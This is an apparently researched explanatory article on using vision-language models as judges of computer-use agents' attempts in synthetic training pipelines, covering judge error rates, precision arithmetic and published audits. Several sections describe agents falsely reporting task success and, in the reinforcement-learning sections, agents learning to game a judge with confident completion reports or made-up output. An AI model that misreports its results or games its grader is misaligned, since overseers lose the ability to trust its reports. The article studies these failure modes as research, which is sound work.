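# Vision-language models as judges of task success in synthetic agent data: reliability and failure modes

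## How models came to grade the data that trains agents

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by viewing images of the screen and clicking, typing or scrolling. Many of these agents are vision-language models, which accept images and text and produce text. An ordinary program converts that text into mouse and keyboard commands. To train such an agent, developers need tasks and examples of successful attempts. People used to supply both, but in a growing number of projects, models now invent the tasks, attempt them and judge whether each attempt succeeded. Attempts judged successful become training data.

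A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave their agent tasks such as finding the starting price of the newest iMac on Apple's website. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot in which a program has numbered each link, button and text box. It writes down a thought, picks a number and an action, and receives the next screenshot. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches the limit of ten steps. The trajectory consists of the instruction, screenshots, thoughts, actions and answer.

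If the last screenshot in the iMac task shows an iMac at the price the agent reported, the attempt probably worked, though a careful grader would also check that the page showed the cheapest version of the newest model. Another task in the same work asked for the trade-in value of an iPhone 13 Pro Max, and the agent gave a detailed answer without ever opening a page about trade-ins. An attempt like this is a false success, in which the agent declares the task done when it is not, and anyone who read only the answer couldn't spot it.

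### From a website's name to training data

Researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Amazon published Proposer-Agent-Evaluator in December 2024. It is no longer current, but it shows every step of the loop clearly.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the tasks. For well-known sites, the prompt contained the site's name, one example task and a list of guidelines, and the model returned 25 new tasks at a time without seeing the site. Zhou and colleagues settled on a pool of 100,000 proposed tasks for the 13 live websites in their main experiment. The guidelines asked for tasks that take three to seven steps, need no login, and can be clearly judged from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, which is what the judge would later see. Some of the tasks were still impossible. For OpenStreetMap, with only the site's name to go on, the model asked for a cinema's current showtimes, which that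 site does not hold. An agent can only fail such a task, so any success the judge records is false.

The agent was LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, in versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Without further training, it failed at nearly every task, so a filter for successful attempts would have had almost nothing to keep. Zhou and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate 11,220 trajectories by Claude 3 Sonnet on 85 other websites. They used all of these trajectories, although their judge rated only 25% of them successful. After this warm-up, the agent began attempting the proposed tasks.

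The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet again. It received the instruction, the agent's final answer and the last three screenshots, but nothing about the earlier steps or the agent's reasoning. Its prompt included a warning that the agent would quite likely make up an answer that the screenshots did not support, and an instruction to mark any such mismatch as a failure. A task with two parts counted as a success only if the agent had done both. The judge gave a single verdict, success or not, which the training program read as 1 or 0.

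The agent was then trained by filtered behaviour cloning. It learned from every thought and action in the accepted trajectories, ignored the rejected ones, and then collected a new batch, with 4,096 trajectories a round on live websites. *PRO-CUA* (2026) reports that this method remains the prevailing way to train computer-use agents, whether the attempts come from people, a stronger model or the agent itself. When the judge rejects a good attempt, the agent only loses some training data, but when it accepts a bad one, the agent learns to copy every step, including the final sentence reporting a result it never found.

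Zhou and colleagues argue that a model's grades can be useful for training even on tasks the model does badly, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Finding a product in a large online shop and adding it to the cart takes many correct moves in a row, whereas confirming that it is in the cart takes one look at the final screen. The argument works for shopping carts but gets weaker as more of the evidence lies outside the final screen. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the final state alone does not settle whether an agent completed a computer task, and that the whole record may run to hundreds of screenshots, which makes grading a hard problem in itself.

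Giving the judge the whole record may not make it more reliable, because a longer record contains more details to miss. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (October 2026) cites earlier findings that judges miss details and hallucinate when they evaluate full trajectories. Its pipeline therefore gives a vision-language judge the instruction and only the last five screenshots, and has it return a 0 or a 1, a setup nearly identical to the 2024 design.

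### One model in every role

Proposer-Agent-Evaluator used different models as agent and judge. *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) used one model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 70B, to propose tasks, attempt them and judge the results. Its pipeline, InSTA, started from the million highest-ranked sites in a public web crawl. Given only each site's address, the model rejected 85% of the sites as unsafe or unsuitable and wrote one task for each of the remaining 150,000. It then attempted those tasks, taking at most ten actions per site.

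InSTA's judge is a language model that reads the task, the list of actions and the final page converted to plain text, but no screenshots. This literature more often uses vision-language models as judges, and error rates measured on InSTA's judge may not carry over to them. The judge outputs a probability $r$ that the agent solved the task, from which Trabucco and colleagues compute a confidence of $2\,|r - 1/2|$, which is zero when the judge is undecided and one when it is certain either way. The judge declared 16.7% of the tasks, about 25,000, solved at full confidence. Trabucco and colleagues also required full confidence that the agent had been on the right track, at least three actions, and no server errors, blocks or captchas, which left 7,463 demonstrations. They observed that the judge tended to give extreme probabilities, so full confidence is a less strict requirement than it sounds.

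In April 2026, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) presented a more elaborate version. Its framework is called Agent-as-Annotators because it divides the work as people do when they build datasets, where one person designs tasks, another carries them out, and a third checks what was done. Google's Gemini 3 Pro filled all three roles.

The task designer gathered more information here than in 2024. Lù and Reddy generated 250 fictional users, among them a data scientist and a graphic designer, and had the model explore each of six self-hosted websites as each user, for up to 20 steps at a time. Each of the 1,500 explorations yielded two tasks, 3,000 in all. Because the model had seen the site, it could refer to products and pages that exist. It also wrote a hint for each task describing what success would look like. One task was to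 create a public code repository with a given name and a README file, then open an issue there with a certain label. According to the hint, both the repository and the issue had to be visible at the end.

The agent attempted each task on a freshly reset site, without the hint or the exploration notes. The judge received the task, the hint, every action with its page address and the agent's reasoning, the first and last screenshots, and the final accessibility tree (a text outline of everything on the page). It assessed whether the agent had looped, whether it had caused side effects, how efficiently it had worked, and whether it had succeeded. Success came last so that the judge would consider possible problems before deciding. The judge passed 2,322 attempts, or 77%, with a range of 69% to 85% across the six sites. Those attempts, split into 16,353 single steps, became training data for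 a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

In all three pipelines, the task exists before anyone attempts it. In others, a model first explores a website, and the instruction is written afterwards to describe what the exploration achieved. Lù and Reddy place two well-known pipelines, NNetNav and Explorer, in this group. An instruction based on something that happened is unlikely to be impossible, but the success criteria then have no independent origin. As Lù and Reddy note, nobody can write a hint in advance for a task that does not exist yet. The judge decides whether a description fits the record from which a model derived it. This is a different test from whether an agent did what someone asked, and probably a more lenient one, so error rates from one setting should not be assumed to hold in the other.

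### Why not a program, or a person?

The obvious alternative to a model judge is a functional check, a program that inspects the environment's state after the attempt. For the repository task, the program could check whether the server has a public repository with that name and whether it contains the issue. Developers use such checks where they are available. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), the reward for reinforcement learning comes from an executable function that inspects the environment's final state. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, treats functional checks and learned reward models as separate sources of feedback, and notes that a task with an executable check needs no learned reward model.

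*OSReward* (2026) reports that existing test environments need a separate hand-written verifier for every task, and that much of what people actually ask agents to do has no outcome a program could check. Writing verifiers by hand is laborious but feasible for a benchmark of 812 tasks. It is impractical for 100,000 tasks generated by a model, or for 150,000 websites that each store their data differently.

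Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could write the checks too. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet three sample verification functions and asked it to write one for each task. It often made up the success condition, such as requiring the agent to end on a web address that did not exist, and most of the tasks became impossible to learn.

Hand-written checks can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues manually reviewed a weak agent's successes on two sites of the WebArena benchmark and found that about half were spurious. The agent had guessed "no" or "N/A" on tasks where the expected answer was that the task was impossible. A functional check is usually more reliable than a model's opinion, but a person writes it with particular mistakes in mind, and it can miss others.

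Human graders are slow. For their validation study, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 trajectories per method and showed annotators every screenshot and action. Five PhD students spent about 40 hours in total on the annotation, which also covered the types of error. One training round on the live sites produced 4,096 new trajectories, and a run has many rounds. Trabucco and colleagues add that people are unreliable on websites they do not know. Their evidence is that only 40% of human-written tasks for obscure sites were feasible. This supports their doubts about human grading only by analogy, because a grader who sees the whole trajectory is in a better position than someone writing a task from a site's description.

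The expense of human labels, which leads teams to use a model judge, can also keep them from finding out how good the judge is. Lù and Reddy say they never measured their judge's false positive rate against human labels because building a reliable annotation interface for long web trajectories would be a substantial project of its own.

### Three senses of "its own judge"

People use the phrase "a model grades its own work" in at least three senses, and evidence for one does not support the others.

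The judge and the agent can be the same model, with the same weights, differing only in their prompts and the information they receive. InSTA and Agent-as-Annotators both work this way.

The judge and the agent can also be related without being the same model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines two such relationships. Models belong to the same family if they are different versions or sizes that share an architecture and much of their pretraining data. Inheritance means that one model started from the other or trained on its outputs. The paper studied single text answers, not agent trajectories, but the definitions apply to both. Inheritance is easy to miss. In Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, Claude graded an agent built on LLaVA, which has a different maker, but the agent had already learned its first web skills by imitating 11,220 Claude trajectories.

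In the remaining sense, a loop is closed when nothing outside it, such as a human label, a functional check or an unrelated model, ever corrects the verdict. This can be true even if the judge and agent have nothing in common, while a model can grade itself in a loop that isn't closed because people audit it every week. Confusingly, developers also say "closed loop" for any pipeline in which results feed back into the choice of new tasks. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a closed-loop system of that kind, in which several different models vote on whether task-specific visual evidence is present, partly to reduce the bias of any single judge.

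Self-judging, strictly defined, means that the judge is the same model as the agent or the task writer, and that no outside check enters the loop. InSTA and Agent-as-Annotators clearly meet this definition. Proposer-Agent-Evaluator also meets it, but only because Claude 3 Sonnet both wrote the tasks and graded them. A final benchmark test does not change these classifications. Lù and Reddy tested their trained student on WebArena, which has hand-written checks, but such a test can only show that the data were good enough to help, not which of the 2,322 accepted trajectories were failures.

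### Counting a judge's mistakes

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which they treat as correct. These labels come from human raters or from a functional check. The comparison gives four counts, which form a confusion matrix. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
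| Judge rejects | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of trajectories that truly succeed before any filtering, here 80 of 200, or 40%. It depends on the agent and the tasks, not the judge.

The false positive rate is the share of truly failed trajectories that the judge accepts, 30 of 120, or 25%. Failure recall is the share of truly failed trajectories that the judge rejects, 90 of 120, or 75%, so the two rates always add up to one. The false negative rate is the share of truly successful trajectories that the judge rejects, 10 of 80, or 12.5%.

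Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that had succeeded. Of the 100 trajectories that this judge accepted, 70 had succeeded, so its precision is 70%, as is the share of successful trajectories in the data an agent would train on. Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both depend on the 30 failures that the judge accepted. The false positive rate divides those 30 by all failures, while one minus precision divides them by all accepted trajectories. Precision therefore changes with the base rate of success even when the judge's error rates stay the same.

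Plain agreement, often reported as accuracy, is 160 of 200, or 80%. It can flatter a useless judge. One that rejected every trajectory in this table would agree with the reference labels 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.8, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge made the same number of acceptances and rejections at random. The judge accepts half of the trajectories and 40% succeed, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on success and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on failure, which gives a $p_e$ of 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge that rejects everything scores 0. Kappa does not distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. A judge that wrongly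 accepts 30 trajectories can score much the same as one that wrongly rejects 30, although only the first adds 30 failures to the training set.

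## What error rates imply by calculation

A judge's two error rates and the base rate together determine how clean the training data will be. Let $p$ be the base rate, $F$ the false positive rate, and $T$ the true positive rate, which is the share of real successes that the judge accepts (one minus the false negative rate). Accepted successes make up a share $pT$ of all attempts and accepted failures a share $(1-p)F$. Precision is therefore

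$$\text{precision} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as a textbook result.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts at synthetic tasks and truly succeeds in 20% of them. The judge has a $T$ of 0.90 and an $F$ of 0.20 (these numbers are also invented), so it accepts 1,800 of the 2,000 successes and 1,600 of the 8,000 failures. Its verdicts are right 82% of the time, but only 53% of the 3,400 trajectories it keeps for the agent to imitate are real successes.

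Cutting $F$ to 0.05 leaves only 400 accepted failures and raises precision to 82%. Raising $T$ to 1, so that the judge never rejects a good attempt, adds 200 successes to the same 1,600 failures, and precision only creeps up to 56%. The reason is easier to see in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{T}{F}$$

Raising $T$ from 0.90 to its maximum of 1 multiplies the odds by only 1.11, while cutting $F$ to a quarter of its value multiplies them by four. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which tests judges on web agents' trajectories, uses precision as its main measure because accepted failures go straight into the training set. None of the 12 judges tested reached 70% precision.

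### Why hard tasks suffer most

The table shows how far precision falls as the agent succeeds less often, again with 10,000 attempts and a $T$ of 0.90.

| Base rate | Kept at F = 0.20 | Real successes among them | Precision | Precision at F = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,500 | 4,500 | 82% | 95% |
| 20% | 3,400 | 1,800 | 53% | 82% |
| 5% | 2,350 | 450 | 19% | 49% |
| 1% | 2,070 | 90 | 4% | 15% |

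As tasks get harder, the judge sees fewer successes and has more failures to accept by mistake. The number of kept trajectories falls much more slowly than the number of real successes, so a developer who watches only the size of the dataset could easily miss the growing share of failures in it. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes the same effect in tools that look for made-up citations. If about 2% of citations are fake, one in 6 to 10 warnings from the best tools is correct. For the most aggressive tools, fewer than one in 35 is correct, even though these tools detect at least 87% of fakes.

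Synthetic tasks are especially exposed, because on the impossible ones, like the cinema showtimes on OpenStreetMap, precision is zero however good the judge.

An average base rate can hide much lower precision on hard tasks. Suppose the 20% base rate above comes from two equal groups of tasks, one where the agent succeeds 38% of the time and one where it succeeds 2% of the time. The judge still keeps 3,400 trajectories, 53% of them good. But 1,070 of them, nearly a third of the dataset, come from the hard group, and only 90 of those (8%) are real successes. The hard tasks are presumably the ones the developer most wanted the agent to learn.

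The table also holds $F$ constant, which is probably optimistic. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) checked model-written programs with a benchmark's original tests and then with much more thorough ones. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Most of this follows from the base rate alone, but wrong solutions that passed were also more common on harder problems. If something similar holds for vision-language judges, precision on hard tasks falls faster than the table suggests.

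### Correcting a measured success rate

A judge's acceptance rate is also a tempting estimate of how good the agent is. It equals

$$m = pT + (1-p)F$$

which in the example is 34%, for an agent that really succeeds 20% of the time. The error can go the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below $F/(F + 1 - T)$ and too low when it is above. For this judge the crossover is at 67%, and an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time would score 83%. The judge squeezes the scale, so that a true difference of 10 points between two agents looks like 7.

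Solving the equation for $p$ undoes the squeeze:

$$p = \frac{m - F}{T - F}$$

Here that is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they warned that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with other estimators. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it with GPT-5.4 judging whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. That judge had a $T$ of 87.1% and an $F$ of 3.2%, so the formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged.

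Estimating $T$ and $F$ for the correction requires human labels. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error is this large partly because $F$ was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two rates was estimated from three labels, and three of four corrected results were below zero, which is impossible.

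Even with more labels, the correction may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues tried it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. It reduced the bias for all six chatbots, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they compared was accurate enough on this data to improve on estimating the win rate from the human labels alone, though a judge did on an easier benchmark. The correction also applies only to the total, so a developer can learn that about 1,600 of the 3,400 kept trajectories are failures, but not which ones.

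### Why the correction can fail in a comparison

The formula assumes that $T$ and $F$ are the same wherever it is applied. Suppose training leaves an agent's true success rate at 20% but makes its failures more convincing, so that $F$ rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The acceptance rate then rises from 34% to 42%. A developer who corrects the new figure with the old error rates gets (0.42 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 31%. The agent has not improved, but the correction has turned a false gain of 8 points into one of 11. The correction divides any discrepancy caused by outdated error rates by $T - F$, so it magnifies the discrepancy more when the judge is less accurate.

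In a real case from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a $T - F$ of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. A different estimator, also with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap about threefold.

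A judge's error rates can differ from one agent to another. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges are more likely to approve flawed trajectories as the capability gap between agent and judge grows. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders in reinforcement learning, cites a model grader that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so $F$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Comparing an agent before and after training therefore requires fresh labels on the trained agent's own attempts.

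### What repeated attempts do

A pipeline can let the agent try each task several times and keep whatever the judge accepts. If a task is impossible and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^8 = 0.83$$

Of 1,000 impossible tasks, about 830 would end up with at least one supposed solution.

Errors on the same task are unlikely to be independent, though. A website might show a page that looks like a confirmation after every failed attempt, and the judge would wrongly accept each one. At the extreme, the judge accepts all eight attempts on 200 of the 1,000 tasks and none on the other 800, and the chance that a task has at least one accepted attempt drops to 0.20. The expected number of accepted failures is still 1,600, but they are concentrated in 200 tasks, each of which gives the agent eight demonstrations of the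 same mistake. Correlation makes a bigger difference if the pipeline keeps only one accepted attempt per task, because the number of false solutions then falls from about 830 to 200.

The true chance is probably somewhere in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question, though they note that some questions are harder than others, which may explain part of the correlation. If the judge's errors were equally correlated, and its acceptance rate varied across tasks following a beta distribution with a mean of 0.20, the chance of at least one acceptance in eight attempts would be about 0.42. This is only a rough guide to vision-language judges, because the 0.53 comes from rule-based answer checkers.

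Retrying a task also does not improve precision, because an accepted attempt is just as likely to be a false positive whether it was the first or the fiftieth. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that retrying until a verifier accepts has a ceiling on accuracy that more compute cannot raise. Retrying only the unsolved tasks lowers overall precision, since the tasks still unsolved after several rounds are mostly the hard ones, where precision is lowest.

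An obvious defence is to ask several judges about each attempt. Three independent judges with an $F$ of 0.20 would all accept the same failure only 0.8% of the time. But judges share errors too. With $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which reduces nine judges to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and switching model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. It may still help somewhat: *SynthAVE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. All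 of these judges graded text or product data, not trajectories.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Unlike filtered behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning uses every verdict as a reward, making accepted behaviour more likely and rejected behaviour less likely. Let $R$ be the true reward, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the judge's errors depend only on whether the attempt succeeded, a failure earns $F$ on average and a success earns $T$, so

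$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid R] = F + (T - F)\,R$$

In the running example, failed attempts receive an average reward of 0.20 and successful ones 0.90. Methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compare each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task, so the 0.20 that every attempt receives has no effect. This leaves the gap between success and failure, which has shrunk from 1 to 0.70. The signal is weaker but still favors success. On an impossible task, errors of this kind push the agent in random directions that cancel out on average.

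Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a theory of how training unfolds. Let $b$ be the probability that the model fails at a given task. In the simplest version, with one good and one bad kind of answer, it changes over time as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{T-F}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. Everything except $T - F$ is positive, so its sign decides the outcome. If it is above zero, failures die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is below zero, failures take over. Noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, hence the title. By their estimate, a $T - F$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise, and accuracy rose or fell on either side of zero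 as predicted.

The theory treats a whole answer as a single choice among a limited number of approaches, and it models the average over very many samples, updated in small steps. It does not apply to impossible tasks, because the model must already succeed sometimes for training to amplify its successes. Reaching the same end point also requires unlimited training and no penalty for straying from the original model. Under a fixed budget, noise lowers accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that with $T - F$ at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared to 20.8 with clean rewards.

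For judges, the most important assumption is that errors depend only on the true outcome. Real errors sometimes appear to fit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow on average, but on a cluster of tasks the tests kept rewarding programs with real bugs.

### Errors that reward a look

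Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic when it depends on the task and the output, for instance on whether the output contains a certain word. An agent can learn to trigger systematic errors but cannot influence random ones.

Suppose a quarter of the agent's failures end with a confident report that the task is done. The judge accepts half of those and 10% of the other failures. Its overall $F$ is still 0.20, so in a validation study it would look exactly like the judge in the earlier examples. Now let $\ell$ be the share of failures that end with such a report. If the judge accepts successes at the same rate with or without one, the average reward is

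$$pT + (1-p)(0.10 + 0.40\,\ell)$$

The agent can raise its expected reward by succeeding more often or by reporting success more often when it fails. Adding a report of success to a failed attempt raises the expected reward from 0.10 to 0.50, which is half the gain from doing the task. Writing that report is also much easier to learn than operating unfamiliar software. On an impossible task, where $p$ is always zero, only the report can raise the reward.

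If the agent learns to end every failure this way, $F$ rises to 0.50. The judge's acceptance rate then rises from 34% to 58%, which would look like a large improvement to anyone who saw only its verdicts, but the true success rate stays at 20% and precision falls from 53% to 31%.

Filtering has a milder version of the same problem. In the example, 2,000 of the 8,000 failures end with a confident report. The judge accepts 1,000 of these and 600 of the other 6,000. The share of failures with confident reports therefore rises from 25% before filtering to 63% among the failures that the agent later imitates.

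Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by training two small models on sums with decimals, where a program can check the answers and researchers can add errors of any kind. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic wrong rejections did too, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. Systematic wrong acceptances did more damage. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell from 86% with clean training to under 1%, as the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output.

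The initial value of $F$ did not predict which of these would happen. In another run, the grader accepted nearly correct answers, and accuracy stalled. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the result was worse. For triggers based on wording, the outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and whether outputs containing it tended to be right. Common triggers led to collapse when they went with wrong answers and to a plateau when they went with right ones.

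By that account, a judge that is biased toward confident closing reports should stop an agent from improving rather than make it worse, since successful attempts usually end with such a report too. This extrapolates far from the calculations, and an agent might instead learn to skip the work and write only the report, much as the models made up their Python output. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has extended Rad and colleagues' analysis to errors that depend on the response, so theory can't yet show which outcome to expect.

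## Audits by the builders of data pipelines

All of these calculations need a judge's real error rates. Several teams have measured how often the judges in their own pipelines are right, most using human labels and one using functional checks. The judges agreed with the reference labels on 83% to 97% of attempts, but these figures don't all measure the same thing because the samples behind them are so different.

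Zhou and colleagues audited Claude 3 Sonnet, the judge in their web pipeline. Three of the other audits concern synthetic data for desktop agents. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes demonstrations that people have checked, stops each one partway, and has a model propose new tasks from that point. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chains short subtasks and summarises each chain as one long task. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects attempts in 16 desktop applications where the agent can mix mouse clicks with typed commands.

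In *Probe to Act*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a browser agent partly on its own attempts, which a judge filters. The last audit comes from *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 133 tasks on simulated iPhone apps, built to test agents rather than train them. A model judges every attempt there too, and the audit breaks down the model's mistakes in unusual detail.

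| Audit | Sample | Who labelled | Blind to the verdict? | What the judge saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (web) | 200 attempts per agent, on benchmark tasks | Five PhD students | Not stated | Last three screenshots, final answer | 8.6% disagreement per attempt, 1.7% on agents' averages |
| Wei and colleagues (desktop) | 100 attempts, drawn after verification | Human annotators | Yes | Task description, trajectory | 87 of 100 agree (interval 79.0 to 92.2%) |
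| Xie and colleagues (desktop) | 100 attempts, about 16 per difficulty level | Human annotators | Apparently not | Task, list of key requirements, selected screenshots | 88% agreement |
| Li and colleagues (browser) | A benchmark subset of 305 tasks | Functional checks | Does not apply | Rubric, most relevant screenshots, all actions | 83.0% agreement |
| Shi and colleagues (desktop) | 960 attempts: 30 accepted and 30 rejected per application | Three annotators | Yes | Actions, command output, up to 15 screenshots | 475 of 480 accepted attempts fully successful; 97.0% agreement and kappa 0.94 after reweighting |
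| Jang and colleagues (phone) | 128 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 | Four annotators, each labelling a share | Not stated | Rubric, all screenshots and actions, final answer | 89% agreement, kappa 0.77 |

### Samples drawn after filtering

Wei and colleagues drew their 100 trajectories after the verification step to check the data the judge had accepted. Assuming that all 100 had passed, the 87% is the judge's precision, and about 13% of the trajectories in the training set don't do what their task descriptions say. That would be about 230 of the 1,777 trajectories in the final dataset, with a confidence interval of about 140 to 370.

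A sample like this leaves out the attempts the judge rejected, so a judge that rejected nine out of ten good attempts could score the same 87% as one that kept them all. The sample also doesn't give the false positive rate, so nobody can use the 87% to predict how clean the data would be with a weaker agent or harder tasks.

ANCHOR's judge also has an easier job than most. If the agent strays from its task, for instance by choosing font size 19 when the task specified 20, a model may revise the task to match. After the attempt, Qwen3-VL-32B writes the final task description and then judges whether the attempt satisfies it. Thirteen mismatches in 100 is a lot for descriptions written to fit the attempt. Wei and colleagues attribute most of the 13 to minor, borderline cases. They may be right, but the agent still trains on those cases.

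### Small samples and visible verdicts

ANCHOR's annotators could not see the judge's verdicts, though this helps little if they knew that every trajectory had passed. AgentSynth's annotators probably could see the verdicts, because they were asked whether the judge's verdict matched human judgment. Reading a plausible verdict makes people more likely to agree with it, so the 88% figure may be somewhat too high.

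AgentSynth's sample of 100 is also too small to measure agreement precisely. The method that reproduces ANCHOR's interval gives 80% to 93% for AgentSynth, so either judge's true agreement could easily be several points higher than the other's. Narrowing the interval to two points on either side would take about 1,000 labels. Results for single difficulty levels are much less certain because each level had only about 16 cases. If the judge were right on 14 of 16, its true agreement could be anywhere from 64% to 97%.

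Xie and colleagues acknowledge that independent tests have found weaknesses in model judges. They suggest that their own judge does better because it first lists the task's requirements and then picks out the relevant screenshots. That's plausible, but the tests also differ in their agents, tasks and labelling methods, any of which could explain the gap.

People also disagree with each other. AgentSynth's evaluators reached a kappa of 0.74 among themselves. In iOSWorld, the judge's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 depending on which of the four annotators supplied the labels, although each annotator labelled different attempts. Some of the disagreements that these audits count as judge errors must come from labelling mistakes or defensible differences of opinion.

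### Easy failures raise agreement

If an agent never gets past the first window, almost any judge will mark the attempt as a failure. A sample full of such attempts produces high agreement without testing the judge much.

In a harder test for AgentSynth, Xie and colleagues took attempts that people had confirmed as successful and altered them slightly to miss the goal, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder. The judge accepted 12% of these near misses. But it accepted 94% of harmless variants, such as a resized window or an extra browser tab, so it wasn't just rejecting anything unusual.

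The same judge scored other agents on AgentSynth's tasks, with 50 tasks at each of six difficulty levels. It accepted none of GPT-4.1's attempts at the three hardest levels, so its false positive rate on those attempts was zero, compared with 12% on near misses. The rate measured in an audit could fall anywhere from zero to 12%, depending on how close the failed attempts came to succeeding.

This matters for training because a better agent's failures are probably less obvious. If an agent succeeded 20% of the time and all its failures were near misses, AgentSynth's two acceptance rates would give a precision of only 66%.

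### Errors that cancel in an average

Zhou and colleagues report an average gap of 1.7% between an agent's success rate as scored by the judge and as scored by people. Wrong acceptances raise the judge's figure and wrong rejections lower it, so these errors can cancel. The judge disagreed with people on 8.6% of individual attempts, so most of its errors must have cancelled.

This allows a rough estimate of how many failures the judge would let into training data. If its errors were similar for every agent, it wrongly accepted either 3.4% or 5.2% of all attempts, depending on whether wrong acceptances were less or more common than wrong rejections. The judge accepted 22.3% of attempts by the trained 7-billion-parameter agent, so between 15% and 23% of those accepted attempts would be failures, even though the agent's overall score would be off by less than two percentage points.

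The real training data may be worse than the data Zhou and colleagues audited. They used tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, rather than the 100,000 tasks that Claude invented, some of which were impossible.

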